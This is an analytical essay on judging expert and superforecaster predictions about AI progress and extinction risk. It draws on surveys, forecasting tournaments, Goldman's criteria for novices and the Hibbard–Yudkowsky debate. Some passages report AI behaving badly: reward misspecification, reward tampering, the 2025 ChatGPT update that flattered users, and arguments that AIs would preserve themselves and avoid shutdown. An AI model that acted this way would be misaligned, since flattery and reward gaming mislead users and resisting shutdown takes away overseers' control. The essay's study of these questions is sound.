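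Other surveys do not ask for a probability. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes one in which more than 4,000 researchers from over 90 countries wrote, in their own words, what worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. A journalist could truthfully report either that half of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of catastrophe for the species or that very few call it their biggest worry. A researcher may think extinction is possible and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here.

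The definition of a catastrophe matters just as much. LEAP asked about the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert put this at 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100; if it is slow, at 0.08% and 2%. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a study of 272 experts, set a much lower threshold, counting a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk more than a 10% chance of causing one by 2030. The two groups could hold the same beliefs even though these figures sound far more alarming than LEAP's.

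### A misreported figure

The LEAP survey asked experts what percentage of its panellists would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, and the average answer was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, an error that titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

titotal illustrates the difference with a panellist who does think that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 20% to report it mistakenly if it doesn't. Her best answer to LEAP's question is then about 36% (0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20). Few people would do this calculation in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster said that he had misread the question. So nobody knows how many of the answers are really about AI and how many are about the panel.

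The institute corrected the text and explained that it had asked about the panel because it wanted a question it could score, whereas people in 2030 might disagree about whether progress had been rapid. That is a sensible aim, but also asking for the plain probability, as titotal suggested, would have taken the panellists only a minute. Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the error, also objected that even LEAP's "slow" scenario includes robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes by 2030, so an expert who expected less than that had no suitable option. Murphy and colleagues reasonably replied that their main findings rest on many other questions.

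### Who answers

Most people invited to these surveys never reply. Of the roughly 4,000 experts on LEAP's lists, only 280 (7%) had completed a survey by November 2025, though others joined through colleagues' recommendations. People with ties to effective altruism, among whom the institute counted anyone who works mainly on AI safety, made up 14% of those it invited but 28% of respondents. Staff of the top AI companies made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of respondents. When the institute gave the first group less weight and the second more, the main results hardly changed, but this reweighting can't show whether the safety researchers who replied think like those who didn't.

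The audience at the Harvard event on AI risk is an extreme case. Kestin and Soares adapted their question from the AI Impacts survey, and the audience's median answer before the talk was ten times that of the researchers surveyed. The wording differed slightly, and the audience chose from ranges instead of writing a number, but most of the gap surely comes from who chose to attend.

Sceptics can also decline to take part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said such questions promote the idea that AI threatens human existence. Grace and colleagues compared response rates across groups of researchers and found that most were similar. But they could not directly check whether response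 rates varied with opinion, because they did not know the opinions of those who declined.

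## Whose predictions about AI have been more accurate

Surveys can show how much people disagree, but finding out who was right requires comparing old forecasts with what happened. Few people have done this for AI, partly because the forecasts that matter most are about things that haven't happened yet. But psychologists have studied when experts in general deserve trust, and their findings give a rough idea of which AI forecasts to take seriously.

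### When experts judge well

In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau argued that the quality of expert judgement depends on the task as well as the expert. Weather forecasters, chess masters and livestock judges had done well in the research he reviewed, while stockbrokers, parole officers and clinical psychologists had done badly. The successful experts saw similar cases again and again, soon learned whether they had been right, and mostly judged things rather than human behaviour.

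Kahneman, co-inventor of the Linda problem, reached a similar conclusion in 2009 with Gary Klein, a psychologist who studied how fire commanders make decisions. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying the failures of intuition, and Klein had spent much of his studying its successes. They agreed that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the subject has stable patterns and the expert has had long practice with good feedback. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether either condition is met.

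Parts of AI forecasting meet these conditions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, says that trends in computing power and the regular gains from training larger systems have real predictive value. People who train neural networks for a living also see many similar cases and get results quickly.

Some parts of AI forecasting give forecasters little chance to learn from past predictions. Leading benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, often become too easy within two years of release, so a forecaster who has learned how scores rise on one must start again on another. Effects on society take longer to appear than test scores, and Hinton's forecast about radiologists took years to check. The first seed AI (an AI able to improve itself) and human extinction can each happen only once. Expertise should therefore help with forecasts of next year's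 systems, but much less with the date of human-level AI or the odds of disaster.

### Old predictions of AI's arrival

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Kaj Sotala looked for signs of expertise in old predictions about AI. They used 257 statements about the future of AI collected by the Singularity Institute, 95 of which gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) report that the dates varied widely and did not converge over time, and that experts' dates looked no different from anyone else's.

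Armstrong and Sotala's data can't show that AI experts know nothing special about timing, though people have cited it as proof. Most of the predicted dates were still in the future, so the researchers could compare the predictions with each other but not with what happened. Experts and non-experts can also give similar dates because the non-experts read the experts. The collection included only people who had chosen to make a public prediction, and the researchers had to turn some vague statements into a single year. All of the data predates the success of deep learning. Still, the experts' predictions did not draw closer together, as they should have if the experts had known much about the date.

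The 2014 paper adds case studies of five famous predictions. One is from 1955, when McCarthy, Minsky and two colleagues proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. This was far too optimistic, but Armstrong and colleagues concluded that a reader at the time should have considered it the most reliable estimate available, because it came from the people who knew most about computers.

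The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy in a 1965 report for RAND. He had no standing in the field and was rude about it, yet he foresaw many of its difficulties. Armstrong and colleagues thought his criticism could have improved AI research if he had been less antagonistic. They wrote that the Dartmouth group should, by every reasonable measure, have been far more reliable than Dreyfus, but that he turned out to be more reliable.

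Dreyfus's case is a good warning against judging by credentials, but it doesn't provide a better method. He is famous because he turned out to be largely right about the AI of his day. Nobody has counted the outsiders who attacked a new science in the 1960s and were wrong, and a reader in 1965 had no obvious way to tell Dreyfus from them.

The other cases are more mixed. Volunteers who checked the predictions in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* found them surprisingly good, but Kurzweil's own assessment was very inaccurate, so forecasters should not assess their own predictions. The philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment about whether a computer can understand anything, contained hardly any predictions, though Armstrong and colleagues found some criticisms in it of the AI of his time. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that advanced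 AIs would want to preserve themselves and acquire resources. Armstrong and colleagues thought this argument worked much better as a warning about what could happen than as a claim that it must happen.

### The Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the first time experts and superforecasters answered the same questions about AI risk for later scoring. The institute recruited roughly equal numbers of superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and other dangers. It wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether those who forecast the near future well held different views about the distant future.

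The 169 participants worked through 172 questions over four months. They first forecast alone, then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. In the third stage, the organisers mixed the two groups. In the fourth, each team read another team's arguments before its members gave their final answers. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants had incentives both to forecast accurately and to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

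That second incentive was a clever way to discourage empty rhetoric, but neither incentive could work properly for a question about 2100, because nobody could score the answer in time to pay anyone. For such questions, the organisers instead rewarded participants for predicting what the others would say, which a participant could do by knowing the other forecasters well, without knowing anything about AI.

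The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. It adds that the two groups barely moved towards each other despite structured debate. Hanson and Yudkowsky, who were friends, had failed to agree after a month of argument. The experts and superforecasters, a much larger group, did little better with four months, an organiser and money at stake.

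One reason may be that each side had an explanation for the other's error. A superforecaster could say that people who already fear AI are the ones who become experts on its dangers. An expert could reply that superforecasters had built their reputations on predicting elections and wars, and knew little about the technology. Both explanations are plausible, and further argument about AI would not refute either.

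### What happened to the 2022 forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. They covered AI, bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own fields. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance.

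Both groups forecast far more accurately than a comparison group of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. This is good evidence that skill or knowledge helps with near-term questions. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend rule.

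The AI questions went differently. Participants had forecast when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad and how well it would do on three benchmarks: MATH, a set of competition problems; MMLU, multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic and professional subjects; and QuALITY, questions about long passages of text. These are the average probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

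| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

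The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0. The event in the Olympiad question happened, so the superforecasters' 2.3% scores (0.023 − 1)², or about 0.95, and the experts' 8.6% scores (0.086 − 1)², or about 0.84. The experts did better, but both groups did much worse than a 50% forecast, which would have scored 0.25.

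The experts' lead is limited evidence, because the same improvement in language models lay behind all four results, making them closer to one test than to four. The experts may also have done better because they tend to expect more progress, which has little to do with knowledge. On climate technology, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off. They thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters thought $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

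In both fields, the experts expected more from the technology than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, but less accurate on climate, where it was slow. Perhaps people tend to be optimistic about the technology they work on, and that optimism happened to be right for AI.

### A Millennium Prize problem

LEAP, the institute's later panel, asked a question that is already out of date. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, and by 2025 mathematicians had solved one. Between 18 August and 15 September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public estimated the chance that AI would solve another, or substantially help to solve one, by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040.

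In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave 10% for 2027, 20% for 2030 and 60% for 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave broadly similar answers. For 2030, the median was 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters, and a quarter of the experts gave at least 50%.

OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, on 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that its AI agents found the solution about 88 hours after the first of them started work, and that a computer check of the proof took another 17 hours. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a computer-verified proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with AI. Every group on the panel had thought it unlikely that either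 result would come so soon.

The experts' low figures are close to what they would have got by simply extending the past rate. One solution in 25 years is 4% a year. If that rate had continued and every new solution had involved AI, the chance of at least one would have been about 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. Many of the doubters mentioned the slow record. The rules of thumb that had beaten individual forecasters in the Persuasion Tournament would have failed here, because the deciding factor was changing fast.

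Panelists who gave high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. Those who gave low forecasts tended to ignore such statements or dismiss them as company talk. One expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems. Hassabis was closer to the truth, although a competitor solved one first. A cautious donor would still have trusted the president, who had no AI to sell. Hassabis's interest in the outcome was a good reason to doubt him, but he also knew things about his company's systems that outsiders did not.

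### Scoring the answers

The question is harder to score than it looks. Under the rules Murphy and colleagues set, the answer is "yes" only if there are credible reports by the Clay Institute of a solution, either by AI or by people who testify that AI helped substantially. If people solved it with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that probably nobody would have produced it without the AI. Without a report from Clay, the answer is "no".

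Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, checked the Clay Mathematics Institute's rules before he answered. He explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that Clay considers a problem solved only if the solution has appeared in a suitable publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians around the world generally accept it. The process took seven years for the one earlier solution. Mayland therefore gave a 2% chance for 2027, however good AI became, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

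On 4 December 2026, the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) called the announcement of the Riemann proof a moment of enormous historic significance. But it said mathematicians still had to reach a rigorous human understanding of the proof, and it defended the "unhurried" pace of its evaluation. The LEAP question doesn't mention the two-year wait, so the Forecasting Research Institute might accept an earlier statement from Clay or wait for Clay's full procedure. The table gives the average Brier score over the three dates for each possible outcome of the question.

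| Resolution | Median expert | Mayland |
|---|---|---|
| Yes for 2027, 2030 and 2040 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| No for 2027, yes for 2030 and 2040 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| No for 2027 and 2030, yes for 2040 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

In the first row, for example, the median expert's forecasts score 0.81, 0.64 and 0.16. Saying 50% each time would score 0.25 in every row. AI has already done the mathematics, but the experts' forecasts could still look very bad or very good depending on how fast a committee works. An expert who said 20% for 2030 might have doubted AI, or might have expected a proof in 2026 and then a long wait for Clay's decision.

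Even if the answer were clear, one question would be weak evidence of who forecasts best. The experts and superforecasters gave almost the same figures, so the question can't show which group is better. Luck also has too much effect on a single result. If an event has a 20% chance of happening, someone who says 40% will still score better than someone who says 20% whenever it happens, which is one time in five. Reducing the effect of luck takes many separate questions, and the three dates here all depend on the same event. The question does fit the pattern of the 2022 forecasts, in which both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI.

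### From test scores to extinction

The institute compared each participant's accuracy on the 38 settled questions with his or her estimates of long-term risk, and the correlations were all close to zero. The best near-term forecasters were about as worried as the worst. Even someone who trusts track records completely would therefore learn almost nothing from this one about whether the 3% or the 0.38% estimate is closer to the truth.

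Waiting until 2100 won't help much either. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be able to score the forecasts, and if it survives, the scores will barely differ. The experts' 3% chance of extinction would have a squared error of 0.0009, and the superforecasters' 0.38% about 0.00001. Because the experts gave survival a 97% chance and the superforecasters 99.62%, survival would raise the odds in the superforecasters' favour by less than 3%.

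Predicting AI benchmark scores and predicting human extinction from AI may take different skills. Both require a sense of how fast AI systems improve, but predicting extinction also requires views on what goals a very capable AI would have, whether people could stop it and how it might kill everyone. Forecasters have had no practice with any of these questions.

There is still a case for using track records. Superforecasters' skill is real in that those who did well in one year of geopolitical forecasting tended to do well in later years. The alternatives also have serious faults: people copy endorsements from each other, judging by credentials would have favoured the Dartmouth group over Dreyfus, and a speaker's confidence may not reflect knowledge. An outsider can at least check a record of past forecasts without understanding the theory, and this test, though imperfect, is better than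 none because people can fail it.

Forecasting records are more useful for checking the assumptions behind a long-term estimate than for checking the estimate itself. A forecaster might put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38% because he thinks very capable AI has only a 10% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 3.8% chance of killing everyone. If he raises the 10% to 50% after surprises like those of 2025 and 2026, his extinction estimate should rise to 1.9%, even if he thinks AI is no more dangerous than before. But a forecaster whose 0.38% comes from confidence that people would keep control of AI could accept any surprise about its progress without changing his estimate.

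The superforecasters of 2022 seem to have expected AI to arrive slowly. They gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI exists, compared with the experts' 9%. By spring 2026, the superforecasters on LEAP's panel expected AGI slightly earlier than the experts did. The 0.38% estimate that people still quote therefore predates a change in superforecasters' views of AI, and anyone who relies on it should at least ask superforecasters again.

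AI researchers' forecasts also change quickly. The RAND review notes that their median date for when machines can do every task better than people moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. Updating on new evidence is sensible, but a change this large suggests that people shouldn't rely heavily on any one survey's date.

### AI systems as forecasters

Some people now ask AI systems such questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the best AI models had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, its continuing test of forecasting skill. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected that the human forecasts came from a single round in July 2024, while the AI systems had kept improving. The institute plans a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

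Dominus (2026) points out in *The Copier Line* that half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and similar forecasting sites, and that forecasters see the current market price or crowd forecast before they answer. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of comparisons. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and they came close to beating the market but didn't clearly do so. When the institute withheld the prices from its own baseline models, the models scored 51.5 on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Forecasters have no good market price to start from on extinction, because nobody could collect on a winning bet.

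Other tests also show a close contest. In the spring 2026 round of the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition for people and machines, humans took the first two places and an AI came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Scott Alexander, who wrote the article, is enthusiastic about these systems and expects them to overtake the best humans soon. But when he asked two of them about the chances of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, which his own movement was working for, they answered 1% and 2.2%. He decided that the question was probably too unusual for their forecasts to be trusted.

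## How a non-expert can choose between disagreeing experts

Nobody can score an extinction forecast in time to act on the result, so a donor or official who has to decide now needs some other way to tell which expert to believe. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, describes a novice who hears two apparent experts contradict each other. The novice has no opinions on the subject that he trusts, and he won't be able to become an expert before he must decide. Another philosopher, John Hardwig, had written that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman was more hopeful. A juror who didn't see a crime can still find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight, and Goldman looked for similar checks on people who claim special knowledge. He suggested five sources of evidence:

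- the arguments the two experts give for their own views and against each other's
- how many other experts agree with each of them
- what other people think of their competence, including their formal credentials
- their interests and biases
- their track records

A dispute on SL4 in June 2006 lets us try all five.

### A galaxy of smiley faces

In 2003, Hibbard drafted a rule that would make human happiness an AI's only initial goal, an idea he had published in 2001. Engineers would first build simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines, which would be rewarded when humans were happy and punished when humans were unhappy. Hibbard called this "unconditional love for all humans".

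In 2006 Yudkowsky circulated a draft chapter on AI, for a book Bostrom was editing, that used Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligent AI with such values would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces. He compared the plan to a story, possibly untrue, about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. In the story, the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather.

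On 5 June, Hibbard (2006) objected in *Reply to AIRisk* that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning with one algorithm. Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, is a way of stating a problem. It separates the system's goal from how the system achieves it, and leaves the method of learning open. Hibbard counted evolution as an example, with survival as the reward. The Army's neural network was only one method, and its failure did not prove anything about other methods.

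He also thought the smiley-face scenario contradicted itself, because it needed an AI clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky answered that the weakness affects anyone who teaches a machine by example, not just the Army's network. In a later message, which Hibbard quoted at length, Yudkowsky imagined an AI that has seen 15 labelled items: three human smiles marked "yes", and 12 dogs, cats, boats and cars marked "no". The AI grows far more intelligent and meets 18 new items, including two human smiles and three molecular smiley faces. There are 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, ways to sort the new items into "yes" and "no", and all of them are consistent with the 15 labels. The AI's choice depends on how it generalises, which its programmers may not know.

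The AI can easily tell a molecular smiley face from a human smile, but it may still count both as smiles, just as it can tell two dogs apart and count both as dogs. More intelligence doesn't help, since a neural network the size of a planet would also have learned to sort the Army's photographs by weather. The programmers wouldn't correct the AI in time either. While it is weak, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody tells it that they don't count. Once it is superintelligent, it can make so many that they outweigh its programmers' frowns.

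Hibbard had already changed the design in a 2004 paper. He proposed that the AI keep learning what happiness is, with people's agreement as the reward, while a separate process learned how to act, with happiness as the reward. He argued that an AI rewarded for agreeing with people would learn that a smiley face isn't a person, because people agree about that almost unanimously. Yudkowsky thought the same problem would recur with the new reward, because the AI could now fill the galaxy with tiny molecular speakers saying "Yes! Good job!"

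### What a reader of SL4 could have found out

Goldman distinguishes statements that only experts can check from statements that anyone can. When an argument consists mostly of the first kind, a novice can still watch how the debate goes. If one expert rebuts every point the other makes, and the other never rebuts any in return, that is some evidence that the first has more expertise. Speed and polish are much weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses have both.

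By this standard, Yudkowsky did slightly better in the argument about smiley faces. He had a reply to the charge of contradiction, and he got Hibbard to accept a correction. Hibbard had written that the AI would "recognize" people as accurately as any human, and he agreed that Yudkowsky's "classify in the same way humans do" was better. The new wording matters because it makes agreement with humans something the designers have to bring about.

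But Yudkowsky left other points unanswered. Hibbard asked him to show in general that reinforcement learning must fail, either at intelligence or at friendliness. Yudkowsky said he meant friendliness. He added that reinforcement learning wasn't adequate for intelligence either, but declined to argue that second claim because he had other work to do. Hibbard also listed six conditions for a fairer test of his ideas. For example, the AI should count a dead person as maximally unhappy, so that it would have no motive to kill unhappy people. Yudkowsky called this "rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic".

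A reader could settle one of the disagreements between Hibbard and Yudkowsky by checking a book. Hibbard had cited the AI researcher Eric Baum as a better-known advocate of reinforcement learning, and Yudkowsky replied that Baum's thesis was Occam's Razor. Hibbard then quoted page 29 of Baum's book, where Baum calls animals "essentially reinforcement learners", and pointed out that the book has a chapter on the subject. Hibbard was right about this, but it has no bearing on what a superintelligent AI would count as a smile.

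Hibbard had stronger credentials than Yudkowsky. However, he worked at his university's Space Science and Engineering Center, and neither a post there nor a degree would have shown that someone understood the goals of superintelligent machines. Yudkowsky said he had picked Hibbard's passage because it came from a peer-reviewed AI journal, but his own citation gives the journal as *Computer Graphics*, so a reader who assumed that AI specialists had approved the idea was probably wrong. Bostrom had, in a sense, appraised Yudkowsky's work favourably, since he was including two of Yudkowsky's chapters in his book.

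A non-expert can learn a lot from the experts' interests. Goldman cites a comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those that drug companies paid for. In the SL4 dispute, Yudkowsky's institute raised money on the premise that Friendly AI was a hard technical problem that others hadn't understood, and Hibbard was defending his own published work. Both men also made concessions against those interests. Yudkowsky promised a footnote with a link to Hibbard's reply, and the published chapter has one. Hibbard said he repudiated the hard-wired values of 2001.

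Goldman thought track records might be a novice's best source of evidence. In 2000, he wrote, ordinary people couldn't say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to look up and see. If someone keeps getting such questions right in advance, a novice who knows no astronomy can infer that she knows something about it. In 2006 there was no superintelligent AI to check predictions against, so the closest thing to a track record was each man's current opinion of his own earlier designs. Yudkowsky could not think offhand of any positive proposal in *Creating Friendly AI* that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard result he had worked out again for himself. He remarked that "it is far easier to say what is wrong than what is right," and thought some of its criticisms of other people's methods still held.

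That admission should have bothered anyone who had given money because they "got" the theory. It also gave SL4 readers a reason to trust Yudkowsky more as a critic than as a designer, and he was acting as a critic when he argued against Hibbard.

### Five experts or one

The remaining test is whether other experts agree. Hibbard named Baum, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter as respected researchers who used reinforcement learning as a framework for AI. They did, but that didn't mean they endorsed human happiness as a safe reward. A reader had to follow the dispute closely to separate the two claims, which is much of what Goldman's novice can't do. Yudkowsky had supporters on SL4, but many of them had learned the subject from him.

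Copied endorsements are much weaker evidence than independent ones. If a claim starts at even odds and each independent endorsement doubles them, five experts raise the odds to 32 to 1, a 97% probability that the claim is true. If all five repeat one source, the odds rise only to 2 to 1, or 67%.

Goldman proves the general point with the example of a guru and his followers. Let X be the guru, Y a follower and H the claim. The evidence that both believe H has a strength of

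P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false) × P(Y agrees with X | H true) / P(Y agrees with X | H false)

where the second ratio covers only cases in which X believes H. A blind follower always agrees, so both of his probabilities are 1 and he adds nothing. More surprisingly, a follower who agrees only 80% of the time also adds nothing if the figure is 80% whether the guru is right or wrong. What counts is whether he would be more likely to break with the guru when the guru is mistaken.

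Most real experts are neither fully independent nor just repeating others. If four colleagues each agree with the original expert 90% of the time when she is right and 60% when she is wrong, each multiplies the odds that she is right by 1.5. Combined with the 2 to 1 odds from her own opinion, that gives about 10 to 1, or 91%. A small group can also outweigh a large one. If three independent experts (8 to 1) disagree with ten who all repeat the same source (2 to 1), the odds are 4 to 1 in favor of the three.

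A novice should ask how each expert came to the opinion. An expert's agreement adds a lot of evidence if they did a separate experiment, or if they heard the argument from a colleague, looked hard for a flaw and didn't find one. By this standard, Tallinn's search for a rebuttal gave his endorsement of the Institute some weight. Goldman thought novices could often presume some independence among scientists, who criticise each other, but he warned that people in the same field often share influences.

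### What happened to the two positions

Hibbard's later work moved towards Yudkowsky's objection. His 2011 paper *Model-based Utility Functions* discusses the argument that AIs will find ways to maximise the formula their designers gave them without doing what the designers intended. Hibbard's remedy was to have the AI score its best understanding of the world instead of its raw observations. An AI that scores the smiles its cameras see can succeed by holding a photograph in front of the lens, but this trick gains nothing if the AI scores its understanding of the world, because that understanding includes the photograph.

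Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) also discusses the danger that an AI will corrupt the source of its rewards, for instance by making people easier to please. He proposed that the AI judge the future by the values of people at a different time, such as those alive before it could change anyone. By then he listed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute among his affiliations.

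Hibbard came to agree with Yudkowsky only in part. He still thought an AI could learn human values accurately, and he still worried about politics, warning that inequality of wealth would probably turn into inequality of intelligence. But he now took seriously the kind of failure he had called a contradiction in 2006. His change of mind is better evidence than the agreement of someone who learned the subject from Yudkowsky, because Hibbard had a strong reason to look for flaws in Yudkowsky's argument.

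Modern AI partly supports both men. Chatbots can explain why a drawing of a smile isn't a happy person, so Hibbard was right that a capable AI would know what people mean. Companies also train chatbots much like his 2004 design. One model learns which answers people approve of, and its scores reward another model for producing them. But the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 flattered its users, and OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A chatbot can distinguish pleasing people from helping them and still do whatever earned the reward. That is much closer to Yudkowsky's point than to the stupid AI Hibbard thought Yudkowsky was describing.

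Neither man believed that ordinary artificial neural networks were the way to build intelligence. A novice might have taken their agreement as settling the question, but today's leading systems are neural networks.

### Eight weeks of argument

Karnofsky gave up waiting for endorsements and examined the arguments himself. A novice with enough time might try the same, but people who have done it don't necessarily end up agreeing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes an attempt in April and May 2023 to find out why the two sides in the Persuasion Tournament still disagreed so much.

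The institute recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were all experts in the subject, and the institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and through the wider effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were subject experts. For eight weeks, both groups read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

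At the start of the project, the median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10%. At the end, the figures were 20% and 0.12%, so the concerned group's median had gone from 250 times the sceptics' to about 170 times. Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their forecasts.

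Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. The institute found that each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which Hanson and Yudkowsky had struggled to do. (A reader of the results noticed one omission. The concerned group's own summary began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, and the sceptics' version of it left that out.)

The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds, mostly ones that events would settle by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap of 22.7 percentage points by only about 1.2 points. Sceptics mostly wanted real demonstrations of danger, while the concerned group cared more about progress in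 alignment research, so evidence that moved one group would often not change the other's views. Another informative crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds, which is a reason to be careful about treating those peers' opinions as independent.

The two groups agreed on more than you would think from the headline figures. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group saw 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

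Much of the dispute was therefore about speed. The groups also differed over how often AIs would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements rested on different starting points. Sceptics assumed the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants thought of the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps.

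The project had only 22 participants, and the institute chose them because they disagreed, so it can't show how most experts would respond to eight weeks of debate. It does show that careful people can study the same material, understand each other and barely change their minds. By contrast, the median in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* rose by 20 points at a single event, so a large change of opinion isn't a sign that an audience has studied the question more deeply.

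A novice can still use the results. Judging whether AI is better compared to slow change or to the arrival of a cleverer species is easier than judging a whole theory of AI, and neither group has special authority on that question. One commenter on the results suggested checking whether the concerned group also trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If its members trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to.

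### Experts outside their field

Some experts are easier to discount because they are speaking outside their field. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, Ballantyne (2018) gives the example of Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and then asserted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it didn't work as he said, and Pauling accused them of fraud.

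The philosopher Ballantyne thinks an expert needs both enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Many questions require evidence or skills from several fields. For example, explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. An expert in one of these fields who confidently answers the whole question is trespassing, and Ballantyne thinks that experts who notice they are doing this should usually become less confident.

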